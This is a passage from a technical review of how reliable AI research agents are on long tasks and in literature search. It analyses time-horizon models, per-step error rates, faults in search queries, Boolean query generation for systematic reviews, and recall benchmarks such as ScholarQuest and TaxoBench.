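The longer tasks also differ from the short ones and may be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The paper takes this as a sign that errors are correlated, but errors that build up over a run can't explain a failure on the first subtask. More likely, the very long tasks have harder first subtasks, or the agent plans badly when given a large task.

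The type of work made a large difference too. Average partial credit on software tasks fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while on document processing it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Web research, the closest of the three to literature work, fell from 0.80 to 0.63, with most of the decline between medium and long tasks. The longest web research tasks require comparing five or more companies or products on about a dozen points, so an agent that gets one point wrong can still complete part of the task.

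### Failure per minute of human work

The data behind Ord's half-life model come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research-engineering tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in minutes of human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Ord showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work explained these results well.

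In the reanalysis that led Ord to drop the constant rate in February 2026, success on a task that takes a person time t follows

P(success) = 0.5 to the power (t / T)^k

where T is the 50% horizon and k describes how the chance of failure changes with length. It is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is lower. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, while the estimate for people is about 0.37. Newer models have improved because their chance of failure is lower at every length.

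*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that involves no chain of steps at all. A Bradley–Terry score is a measure of strength related to the Elo ratings of chess players. If an agent's horizon T is its strength and a task's length t is the strength of its opponent, the agent succeeds with probability T / (T + t). A long task is then simply a harder opponent. This fits the data about as well as a constant rate does. The four versions agree at the 50% horizon, where most of the evidence lies, and diverge elsewhere:

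| Task length | Constant rate | AI agents, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. The difference is greatest for users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the longest task it completes 99% of the time would take a person about ten minutes if the rate is constant, but less than 40 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the one with k, yet gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. None of these figures is reliable enough to use for work that has to be right 99% of the time.

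The explanations also predict different results for a long but easy job, such as screening 500 abstracts. If failure comes from a chain of steps, the job's length alone makes failure more likely. If it comes from difficulty, an agent that can judge one abstract should have little trouble with the rest, and ten minutes spent reconciling two contradictory trials may be riskier than a day of screening. METR's data don't settle which explanation is right, because its longer tasks also tend to be harder.

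*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives more evidence against a constant failure rate per minute. Fithian used results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans, without assuming a simple relationship. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that completes 90% of 3-minute tasks would complete only 35% of 30-minute tasks.

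These results don't contradict the falling accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment followed single runs, while the time-horizon curves compare tasks of different lengths. Zhao's proof implies that such a curve can suggest a declining chance of failure even if the chance rises within every task.

The horizons have grown quickly and become less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and, for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the test had few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic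 error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving where a program can check the result, but did worse where the work requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Literature research involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether a paper exists, but it takes judgment to decide whether a search is complete or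 which of two studies deserves more weight. A horizon of many hours on software therefore doesn't carry over to a literature review.

### Many errors and many correct answers

Yu and colleagues recorded what went wrong at each step of a web search, which none of these experiments did. They studied an agent built on the open model MiroThinker-30B, and their error counts are the strongest counterexample to the multiplication rule. They marked every step that contained a system-level (technical) error. The benchmarks GAIA and XBench-DS contain questions that need several steps of search or reasoning, while the questions in BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart are about facts that are hard to find on the web.

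| Question set | Steps per question | Steps without a system-level error | Correct answers | System-level errors per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 42 | 27.9% | 63% | 83 |
| XBench-DS | 44 | 62.8% | 73% | 60 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 62 | 78.8% | 42% | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 47 | 75.1% | 17% | 14 |

If the share of clean steps were the step success rate, the rule would predict fewer than one correct answer in 600,000 runs on each of these sets. It would also rank the sets in the wrong order. The agent had its lowest share of clean steps on GAIA and its second-highest on BrowseComp, yet it answered nearly four times as many questions correctly on GAIA.

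The last column shows the number of system-level errors in a set, including those in successful runs, divided by the number of questions the agent got wrong. On GAIA there were 3,145 errors and 38 wrong answers. Even if each wrong answer had been caused by a single system-level error, only about one error in 83 would have been fatal on GAIA, and one in 14 on BrowseComp.

Most of the errors on GAIA were easy to recover from. In about three quarters of them, the agent chose the wrong tool, for example by pasting a web address into a search engine or looking up a preprint's number on Wikipedia. Such a search returns nothing useful, so the agent loses one step and tries something else. Pages that blocked the agent made up 1% of the errors on GAIA but 34% on BrowseComp. Blocked pages can do more harm, because an agent may have no other way to get a fact that appears on only one page.

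Even so, blocked pages probably explain only a small part of the low score on BrowseComp. A step counts as clean if the tool call works, even if the query was hopeless or the agent overlooked the answer in the results. Yu and colleagues recorded these task-level errors separately. On GAIA, 62% of runs had none and 63% ended in a correct answer, and on BrowseComp both shares were 17%. The match may be partly circular, since a judge given the outcome is more likely to look for a mistake in a failed run. A run can also reach the correct answer despite a task-level error. With GPT-5-mini in place of MiroThinker-30B, only 19% of runs on XBench-DS had no such errors, but 41% ended in a correct answer.

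The multiplication rule should therefore use the rate of fatal errors, which are those the agent won't repair before it answers. If that rate is constant, working backwards from the correct answers puts it at about 1.1% per step on GAIA and 3.7% on BrowseComp. The recorded system-level error rates were 72% on GAIA and 25% on BrowseComp. An operator who tried to improve this agent by counting failed tool calls would therefore work on GAIA first, which would mostly save time and money but wouldn't make many more answers correct.

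Whether an agent recovers from an error also depends on how it chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When it chose each move by how promising that move looked at the time, it rarely recovered from an early mistake. It recovered far more often when it first simulated where each move would lead. But it failed with either method when the researchers forced it to start with a tempting move in the wrong direction. Web search is harder in one respect, because an agent can't simulate a page's contents before opening it.

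### When the rule is a fair estimate

The multiplication rule works best when every item has to be right and nothing alerts the agent to a mistake. Copying 30 results from papers into a table is one example. If the agent gets each number right 99% of the time, the rule gives a 74% chance that the whole table is correct. The 99% has to be measured on tables of similar length and papers of similar difficulty. If many errors share a cause, such as a misread column heading that makes ten numbers wrong, the chance of a perfect table is higher than 74% for the same average accuracy.

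The multiplication rule usually makes searching and downloading look much less reliable than they are, because an agent that hits a dead link can often find the same paper elsewhere. A run with thirty failed calls may still find everything it needs.

The multiplication rule overestimates an agent's reliability when the step success rate comes from short or easy tasks. An agent that applies a review's inclusion criteria correctly to the first five papers may have stopped applying one criterion by the fortieth. The rule also overestimates reliability when the rate reflects only logged errors, because every tool call in a run can succeed and the agent can still miss the most important paper.

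Someone who runs a research agent can find out which case applies by measuring how often it produces a fully correct review at two different lengths. If it does so 80% of the time for ten papers, the rule predicts 64% for twenty similar papers. A much higher result suggests that the agent repairs some of its errors or that the reviews vary in difficulty, and a much lower one suggests that it handles later papers less accurately. Telling 64% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes well over a hundred runs at each length.

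## Writing the search queries

A research agent usually turns the user's question into shorter search queries, then writes more after looking at the results. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a bad query usually still returns a full page of results, and nothing on that page shows which papers are missing.

### From a question to queries

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the median number of web search queries that chat assistants sent per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. The queries contained far fewer words than the prompts. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. Some shortening is necessary because much of a long request is no use to a search engine, but it may remove one of the user's conditions.

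Later queries often use words from earlier results. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million searches that agents sent to one research search service between June and December 2025. On average, 54% of the words that were new to a query had already appeared in the results of earlier searches in the same session. Some of these matches must be coincidence, and the logs don't record what the agents read, but the figure suggests that agents pick up a field's vocabulary as they search. This helps when the first results are good, but if those results use a term in the wrong sense, later queries may well repeat the mistake.

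Suppose a user asks for papers since 2022 that compare method A with method B on small datasets, leaving out medical imaging. There are several ways to get the query wrong:

| Fault | Query | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | method A | Thousands of papers, few of which mention B |
| Too literal | the exact phrase "A versus B on small datasets" | No papers that say "limited data" or "few samples" |
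| Condition dropped | A B comparison | Mostly papers on large datasets |
| Exclusion used as a keyword | A B small datasets medical imaging | Medical imaging papers at the top |
| Wrong database | the right words, in a database of clinical studies | Only medical papers |
| Repeated after failure | B versus A, small datasets | Nearly the same list as before |

An agent can reasonably leave a condition out of the query if it checks the condition later. For example, it can search for "A B comparison" and check the size of each dataset as it reads, so that it doesn't miss papers that describe their data in unexpected words.

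### How often the queries are at fault

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to read each run and label its task-level errors. The label "ineffective query" covers queries that are too broad, don't fit the task, or that the agent keeps repeating with little change after useless results. A "rabbit hole" is when an agent spends several steps on irrelevant pages. The figures below are numbers of runs, out of 103 on GAIA and 100 on each of the other sets.

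| Question set and model | No error | Ineffective query | Stopped too early | Relied on snippets | Overlooked evidence | Rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, MiroThinker-30B | 17 | 47 | 4 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 41 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| BrowseComp-zh, MiroThinker-30B | 45 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| BrowseComp-zh, GPT-5-mini | 27 | 20 | 38 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| GAIA, MiroThinker-30B | 64 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
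| GAIA, GPT-5-mini | 53 | 3 | 41 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| XBench-DS, MiroThinker-30B | 72 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini | 19 | 3 | 75 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ineffective queries were the most common type of failure for both models on BrowseComp, where the facts are hard to find, but were rare on GAIA and XBench-DS. In one run, the agent had to identify a band or a music video from clues. It searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, for videos about grief between mother and child, and for national tragedies, but never opened a page that could have confirmed or ruled out a guess.

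GPT-5-mini instead tended to stop too early, doing so in 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS. Its overall score was 41%, so at least 16 of those runs still ended in a correct answer. Some of these answers may have come from the model's training data or from guesses based on partial evidence.

These labels are rough. GPT-5 had the correct answers, and it may have attributed some failures to the queries when the search engine didn't cover the right page. The published instructions also omit two of the categories in the results (snippets and overlooked evidence), and MiroThinker's counts for BrowseComp add up to 106 for 100 questions. The difference between 47 ineffective queries on BrowseComp and 3 on GAIA is too large for these problems to explain, but they could explain the difference between 47 and 41.

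*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) supports the same conclusion without using a model to diagnose the failures. Liu and Zhu ran six agents on 830 questions for which people had already marked the documents that contain the answer. For five of the agents, no search had returned any of those documents in 52% to 64% of failed runs. In the remaining failed runs, the agent had found at least one but still didn't answer correctly.

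Checking that queries are well formed would catch few of these failures. On BrowseComp, 114 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps (2.4%) contained a query with broken syntax or a meaningless one, such as "find info". Choosing the wrong place to search was more common on the Chinese set, where it made up a third of system-level errors.

### Searching again after a failure

When a search fails, the agent should next search for something different or search somewhere else. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item and found that in 9% of them, the two queries differed only in word order, formatting or synonyms. Many of the other follow-ups changed the search but didn't improve it. After searching for the release year of something called "Desertion", Claude put all its guesses into the next query, adding the words "book film movie" and four different years.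 It apparently didn't know what kind of work "Desertion" was, and a query about its author or director might have settled that.

*A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents also often return to queries from much earlier in a run, probably when they get stuck in long loops. Ning and colleagues saw the most repetition in fact-finding sessions, where it increased over time. Repeating a query to an unchanged database returns the same papers, and a paraphrase may do little better if the search engine ranks papers by meaning.

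More searching doesn't make up for this. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy (74.1%) with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest (38.0%) with a median of 33. The most accurate agents also sent far fewer redundant queries. Redundant queries may be a symptom of failure as much as a cause, because an agent that is stuck will tend both to repeat itself and to fail. Either way, repetition is a useful warning sign, and a harness can detect it by comparing each new list of results with the earlier ones.

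### Finding papers instead of facts

*ScholarQuest* (June 2026, later revised) tests how well agents find computer science papers. Its 1,111 queries cover four kinds of request. The last column gives recall in the first 100 results for PaperScout, the best complete system overall.

| Kind of request | Example | Queries | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a method | Deep reinforcement learning for video summarization | 302 | 40.8% |
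| Names a dataset or setting | Privacy and security in healthcare | 322 | 34.1% |
| Asks for a comparison | Transfer learning outperforms random initialization | 170 | 32.7% |
| Limits the scope, often by excluding something | Software maintenance tools, but not static analysis tools | 317 | 18.2% |

PaperScout's overall recall was 31.2%. The reference answers are imperfect because language models selected them from titles and abstracts. Experts checked a sample of 150 accepted papers and agreed that 86% fully matched the query.

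For a smaller set of 100 queries, researchers rewrote unclear requests, removed wrong answers and searched for missing ones. General-purpose models then searched with the same tools. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an overall recall of 64.8%. Its recall was 81.7% when the request named a dataset or setting and 40.5% when the request limited the scope. These figures count everything the model returned, so they aren't comparable with PaperScout's first 100 results. In the first 50 results, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 33.4%, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.6%. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs failed and weren't counted, including four of the 25 with a limited scope.

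GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter queries than Gemini (3.0 words on average, compared with 5.0) and tried more variations. Each of its searches found 17 new papers on average, compared with 7 for Gemini. But GPT-5.6 Sol had its own instructions for writing keyword queries, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

Varying a query can turn up papers that the first version misses. In one example, a user asked for papers on deep reinforcement learning for video summarization, and there were 11 to find. PaperScout's first query, "deep reinforcement learning AND video summarization", found one. Dropping "deep" found three more, restoring it and adding "action selection" found another four, and a query with "keyframe selection" found one more. PaperScout found the last two only by following citations from papers it already had. Two other agents, SPAR and PaSa, began by searching for a "literature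 review" and for "survey papers", which the user hadn't requested. PaSa's first query found five papers, more than PaperScout's, but PaSa ended with seven of the 11 and SPAR with eight.

### When the user excludes something

In another case, the request was essentially for papers on remote replication (copying stored data to another site) but not local replication. PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout all searched for the excluded topic, and none of them found any of the eight relevant papers.

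For example, an agent might search for "remote replication excluding local replication". A keyword search engine generally ranks a paper higher for each query word it contains, so papers about local replication, or about both kinds, move up the list. An engine that ranks by meaning can make a similar mistake, because a sentence about excluding a topic still resembles other text on that topic. The agent then follows citations from the most promising results, which leads it further into the literature the user wanted to avoid.

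It is usually safer to search only for "remote replication" and exclude papers on local replication while reading the results. Some databases offer a NOT operator, but "NOT local replication" would also remove a paper on remote replication whose abstract mentions the local kind for contrast.

Requests with exclusions also give the agent little to search for. In the example about software maintenance tools other than static analysis, 10 of the 12 reference papers are about repairing programs automatically, and none has "software maintenance" in its title. To find them, an agent has to work out what other kinds of maintenance tool exist and search for each one. The list also looks incomplete, since there must be many more than 12 papers on such tools. An agent that found good papers on a kind not listed would get no credit for them in recall. The low score for such requests may therefore be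 partly due to the test, although GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the curated queries show the same weakness.

### Boolean queries for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a narrow question, and its authors publish their search so that others can repeat it. The search is usually a Boolean query, which selects papers by strict logic instead of ranking them. A simplified query about immune responses to rabies vaccines might be:

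(rabies OR "rabies virus") AND (vaccine OR vaccination OR immunization) AND (antibody OR immunogenicity OR "immune response")

Each bracketed block stands for one concept. A paper must match at least one term in every block. Adding a synonym with OR can only add papers, and adding a block with AND can only remove them.

Every AND block can therefore lose relevant papers. If each of three blocks keeps 90% of the relevant papers, and their misses are independent, the whole query keeps about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no paper is missed by more than one block, to 90%, if all three blocks miss the same papers. Papers without an abstract would push it toward 90%, because every block has less text to match. If misses are independent, adding a fourth block that keeps 90% would reduce recall to 66%, while adding enough synonyms for each of the three blocks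 to keep 97% would raise it to 91%. Removing the block on immune responses would raise recall from 73% to 81%, but someone would have to screen all the other papers on rabies vaccines.

Medical databases also attach standard subject headings to papers. In PubMed, a search for the heading "Rabies Vaccines" can find a paper whatever words its authors used. Language models sometimes write plausible headings that don't exist. Two of the models in the reassessment described below used "Rabies Immunization", which doesn't appear to be a real heading. An invented heading matches nothing, which does no direct harm in a block with good synonyms, but if it is the only term in a block, the whole query returns nothing. It is unclear how often models invent headings, because the reassessment checked whether whole queries worked, not whether each heading existed.

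*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) lists other common faults found in earlier studies. Models leave out synonyms and clinical jargon, add date limits for no reason, and seldom use wildcards, which match several endings of a word. They also omit the tested filters that librarians use to pick out randomized trials.

*A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) reports a test outside medicine, in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote Boolean queries from the titles and objectives of 1,212 reviews, with no examples to follow. The queries had an average recall of 9.9%. Simplified versions of the experts' own queries reached 34.2%, and a search engine that ranked papers by meaning reached 70.2%. But that engine could return up to 1,000 papers per review, and only 5.7% of the papers it returned were relevant.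 All the recall figures may be too low, because the papers counted as relevant seem to include each review's whole reference list, even background reading that its search was never meant to find. The comparison between the two sets of Boolean queries is more informative, since both were scored the same way.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

In 2023, a team led by Shuai Wang found that ChatGPT's Boolean queries could reach a recall of about 50% on a collection of medical reviews. A year later, Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce the work and got no more than 15%. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the difference to queries that didn't work, which the first study had replaced and the second had counted as they were.

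A query with an unclosed bracket or an impossible combination of terms can return nothing, so its recall is zero. If seven out of ten queries return nothing and the other three each find half of the relevant papers, average recall is 15%, even though the working queries average 50%. The reassessment therefore checked each query for correct brackets and operators, ran it in PubMed, and accepted it if it returned between one and a million papers. Otherwise the model tried again, up to 20 times. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 51%, compared with 14% in Staudinger and colleagues' study.

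The studies also got different results for a method that starts from one relevant paper the user already has. Its recall was 52% in the first study and 3.5% in the second, which had picked the starting paper at random. The reassessment got 64% by using whichever starting paper worked best, but a user can't tell which one that is without already knowing which papers are relevant. Joining the queries from all the starting papers with OR avoids the choice. For GPT-3.5 this gave a recall of 74%, about the same as the experts' queries, but only one in 5,000 of the papers retrieved was relevant, compared with about one in 29 for the experts.

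The reassessment comes from the same team as the 2023 study, so the team was defending its own result, but its explanation makes sense and is easy to test. The medical reviews are available online, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, the best average recall on the first collection was 65%, from OpenAI's o1, compared with 84% for the experts' queries.

The queries also vary more than the averages show. For one review of rabies vaccines, the experts' query had a recall of 95%. With the same prompt, recall was 62% for GPT-4o mini, 42% for Llama 3.1, and zero for GPT-4 and two other models. All three queries with zero recall required papers to be systematic reviews or meta-analyses, apparently because the models confused the kind of paper the user was writing with the kind the user needed to find.

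The same model can also write different queries each time. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LEADS to write search terms for medical reviews. One attempt per review gave an average recall of about 25%, and combining the results of ten attempts gave more than 70%. Some of the improvement may come from having a longer list of results, but ten identical queries wouldn't have improved recall.

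### Writing the query in stages

Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, split query writing into steps, each with its own prompt to GPT-4o mini. The model first identified the review's population, treatment, comparison and outcome. It then turned these into concepts, listed keywords for each concept, and joined the keywords with OR and the concepts with AND.

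The test covered 81 medical reviews. When the process began with the dataset's descriptions of the population, treatment and so on, average recall was 62%, and 18 queries found none of the relevant papers. In the full version, the model first wrote out the review's objective and then wrote those descriptions itself. Average recall rose to 87%, the number of queries that found no relevant papers fell to three, and the number that found all of them rose from 35 to 62.

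Much of the improvement came from avoiding complete failures. If 15 of the 18 failed queries had become as good as the average working query, recall would have risen to about 77%, and that rise would account for roughly three fifths of the total gain. Both versions wrote the query in stages, so the result is better evidence for describing the question well than for using stages. The paper also compares its 87% recall with 24% for LEADS, but LEADS had a much harder test because it received credit only for its first N results, where N is the number of relevant papers in the review.

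The study probably overestimates the results a user would get. The model took each objective from the title and abstract of the finished review, which someone starting a new review doesn't have. The study also left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 papers and didn't report precision, so it is unclear how many irrelevant papers a user would have to screen.

Nasser and colleagues also examined five of the queries that had done badly. One query specified "adults" where a paper referred to "workers". In three others, the objective didn't capture what the review was about. When the researchers replaced it with the objective from the review's original plan, all three queries found every relevant paper. It is therefore worth checking that the agent has the right objective before changing the keywords in a failed query.

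### Checking a query before trusting its results

The simplest check is to note where the agent applies each of the user's conditions, whether in the query, in a database filter or while reading, and whether it has missed any. The agent should also have a reason for anything in the query that the user didn't ask for, such as a date limit or the word "review".

The next step is to run the query and check the number of results. If there are none, running each block separately will often show which one is causing the problem. A result count between one and a million, as in the reassessment, shows only that the query works. Three of the rabies queries worked but found nothing relevant. Looking up each subject heading in the database's list also helps.

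A better test uses a few relevant papers from another source, such as a colleague or an older review. The agent shouldn't have used these papers to write the query, because the query would then probably find them anyway. If the query misses one, removing the blocks one at a time shows which block excluded it. Finding all of them is encouraging but doesn't prove much about papers nobody knows of, because a query with a recall of only 74% would still find ten out of ten about one time in 20.

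Because models write different queries each time, the user can also ask for a second query without showing the model the first. If the second query returns several relevant papers that the first one missed, the first wasn't good enough. For a systematic review, a librarian should check the final query. Gong and colleagues mention a standard for this check, PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies).

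An agent shouldn't report a gap in the literature until someone has searched for that topic directly. *PARIS* (2026) describes an automated literature review that included no papers on removing duplicate search results. Tools for this already existed, including one published in 2022, but the review's queries had missed them.

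## Finding enough of the relevant papers

A relevant paper appears in an agent's report only if the database contains it, one of the agent's queries returns it, the agent notices it among the results, and the agent keeps it in the final selection. If each of these four stages lets through 80% of the relevant papers that reach it, the report includes only about 41% of all relevant papers (0.8⁴). It helps to know which stage loses the most papers, because a better query can't find a paper that the database lacks.

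Some AI research systems lose relevant papers by design. The survey-writing system in *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) uses each section's title as a query and takes the 60 most relevant papers. It then removes any without a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), however good they are. Finally, it adds 20 papers from the citation network and keeps 50. Human reviewers lose papers too. In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) couldn't obtain 25 of the 229 papers they wanted to read for their review.

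### Recovering the papers in an expert survey

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) measured the losses from all four stages together. It used 72 highly cited surveys about large language models, each with a diagram that sorts papers into categories. The papers in those categories, about 53 per survey, were the reference set. Agents received each survey's topic and had to find and organize the literature themselves.

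In the first results, from January 2026, the best of seven deep research products was OpenAI's o3, with a recall of 20.9%. The other six ranged from 3% to 15%. Even o3's figure may be a little flattering, since its average over three runs was 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents:

| Agent | Papers listed | Expert papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 11 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
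| Kimi K3 | 66 | 11 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 13 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 13 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

Recall rose mainly because the newer agents listed more papers. Qwen3.8-Max listed 136 more than o3 and found about two more of the experts' papers. But the newer agents also had a harder task, because they received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys. Listed papers that came out after the survey also lower precision because they can't count as correct, and this probably affects the newer agents more. The table therefore doesn't show that the newer agents search less well than o3.

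Finding a good survey helps an agent only if it goes on to read the bibliography. Some agents found the source survey but did not use its bibliography, which contains every paper in the reference set. The seven original products together listed the survey 119 times. Qwen's older agent accounted for 77 of those, yet its recall was 4.4%.

### Whether a bibliography is a fair standard

An agent can score badly against an expert's list because it missed important papers or because it chose different ones that are just as good. Zhang and colleagues had only one list per survey, so it is unclear what recall a second expert would have achieved.

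Bibliographies also contain papers that no topic search should be expected to find. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, had a language model rate the citations in 250 computer science papers. It rated 51% of them at least moderately relevant to the citing paper, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers that the best automatic systems chose in lists of the same length. Many of the low-rated citations were to software or foundational work, which authors have good reason to cite even when the abstract has little to do with their topic. Authors also cited their own or a co-author's work more often, in about 5% of citations compared with 2% of the automatic choices, but that can explain only a small part of the 35-percentage-point gap.

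This comparison favours the automatic systems because they and the judge both worked from the citing paper's full text and the candidate's title and abstract. Background citations also matter less in Zhang and colleagues' test, which counts only papers that the survey's authors placed in a category.

A bigger problem is that the lists leave out useful papers. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed researchers some related papers that they hadn't cited in their own finished work, and the researchers judged 35% of them useful. So if an agent's precision is 14%, the other 86% of the papers it found may include many useful ones. Recall is easier to interpret, because experts chose the papers that the agent missed. But it is better for comparing agents than for estimating how much of the whole literature they miss.

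### Finding papers that would have helped

Kim and colleagues based their test on researchers' judgments about their own projects. A language model drafted research questions that 207 computer science projects might have started with, and 184 lead authors corrected them. These lead authors then marked which earlier papers had advanced the work or could have done so. The test has 207 core questions, with about three target papers each, and 687 questions about particular subfields, with about six each. For each question, the systems searched a collection of 191,000 papers, limited to those released before the project's own paper.

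The paper mainly compares the agents with embedding retrievers, search engines that convert each text into a list of numbers and rank papers by how close their numbers are to the question's. The best retriever had a recall of 0.48 in its first 20 results. An agent built on GPT-4.1 had 0.42, and one built on o3 did worse. The paper's summary says the agents searched with that same retriever, but its description of the experiment says they used a different one, Gemini Embedding 2. Averaging Gemini Embedding 2's results over all the questions gives about 0.44, so the GPT-4.1 agent trailed its own search tool by roughly 0.02 rather than 0.06.

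The retriever that scored 0.48, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, also had an advantage because Kim and colleagues had used it to help choose the uncited papers that authors reviewed. On core questions, where 95% of the targets came from the project's own bibliography, the two retrievers scored almost the same (0.37 and 0.38). The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the agents did no better than a single search with the tool they already had.

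The researchers chose GPT-4.1 and o3, which are old models, because their training data ended before any of the projects' papers appeared. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.51, but it may have seen those papers in training. On two sets of 23 core questions, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the retriever by 7 points for papers that came out before its training data ended and by 6 points for later ones, so memory probably doesn't explain its lead. On subfield questions, no agent beat the retriever in this comparison.

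A perfect score isn't realistic. One project asked why a technique for steering image generators works, and its author credited a 2018 paper on a statistical method for comparing two datasets. Nothing in the original question pointed to that paper. The author looked for such a paper only after finding that the project's equations contained a difference between two covariance matrices. In a small check on one project, co-authors picked out only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author marked.

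### Where the papers drop out

The retriever's first 100 results for the original question contained 70% of all the target papers. Of those, the GPT-4.1 agent had 57% in its final top 20 and the o3 agent had 48%, or 40% and 34% of all targets. Kim and colleagues describe this as agents dropping papers they had found, but the two cutoffs differ. Each search showed the agent only ten results, so a paper ranked 60th counts as dropped even if the agent never saw it. A separate count of what the GPT-4.1 agent saw gives a clearer picture:

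| Stage | Share of target papers |
|---|---|
| In the collection | 100% |
| In the retriever's top 100 for the original question | 70% |
| Returned by at least one of the agent's searches | 46% |
| In the agent's final top 20 | 41% |

The first figure is 100% by design, which isn't guaranteed with a real database. A few papers came from outside the top 100, so each stage isn't strictly a subset of the one before. Even so, the agent lost 54% of the targets before it could judge them and only about 5% afterwards. Better judgment about which papers to keep would have raised its recall to 46% at most.

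The o3 agent lost more target papers at the selection stage. Its searches returned about half of the targets, but its final list included only 36%. In one run, its first search ranked two of the four target papers first and fifth, but the agent left both out of its final list.

Stronger models have more to gain from better search results. For 50 core questions, the researchers took the retriever's top 20 papers and swapped in any target papers that were missing. When the models reordered this list instead of the original, Claude Fable's recall in the top five rose from 31% to 60%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 27% to 38%.

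### Why more searches through one retriever add little

Extra searches help most when each has an independent chance of finding a paper, but searches through the same retriever are far from independent. The agents' first search, which used the question as written, returned about two thirds of all the target papers they saw.

An embedding retriever returns the papers closest to the query, and a reworded question is usually close to the original. On average, the target papers were no closer to the question than related papers that the authors had rejected. When GPT-4.1 wrote up to five expanded versions of each question and the researchers merged the results, recall fell from 40% to 37% on core questions and from 42% to 41% on subfield questions. Recall fell to around 20% when the search used invented abstracts of papers that might have been helpful.

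A follow-up search can still help if it brings in a new idea. For a question about speeding up image generators, the o3 agent searched for work on how they produce low frequencies first, and found a target paper that ranked below 100th for the original question. But follow-up searches can also drift away from the question. For a question about how agents learn from past experience, three of the four target papers were in the retriever's top 30. The GPT-4.1 agent saw only the first ten results, moved on to general searches about transfer learning, and found none of the target papers.

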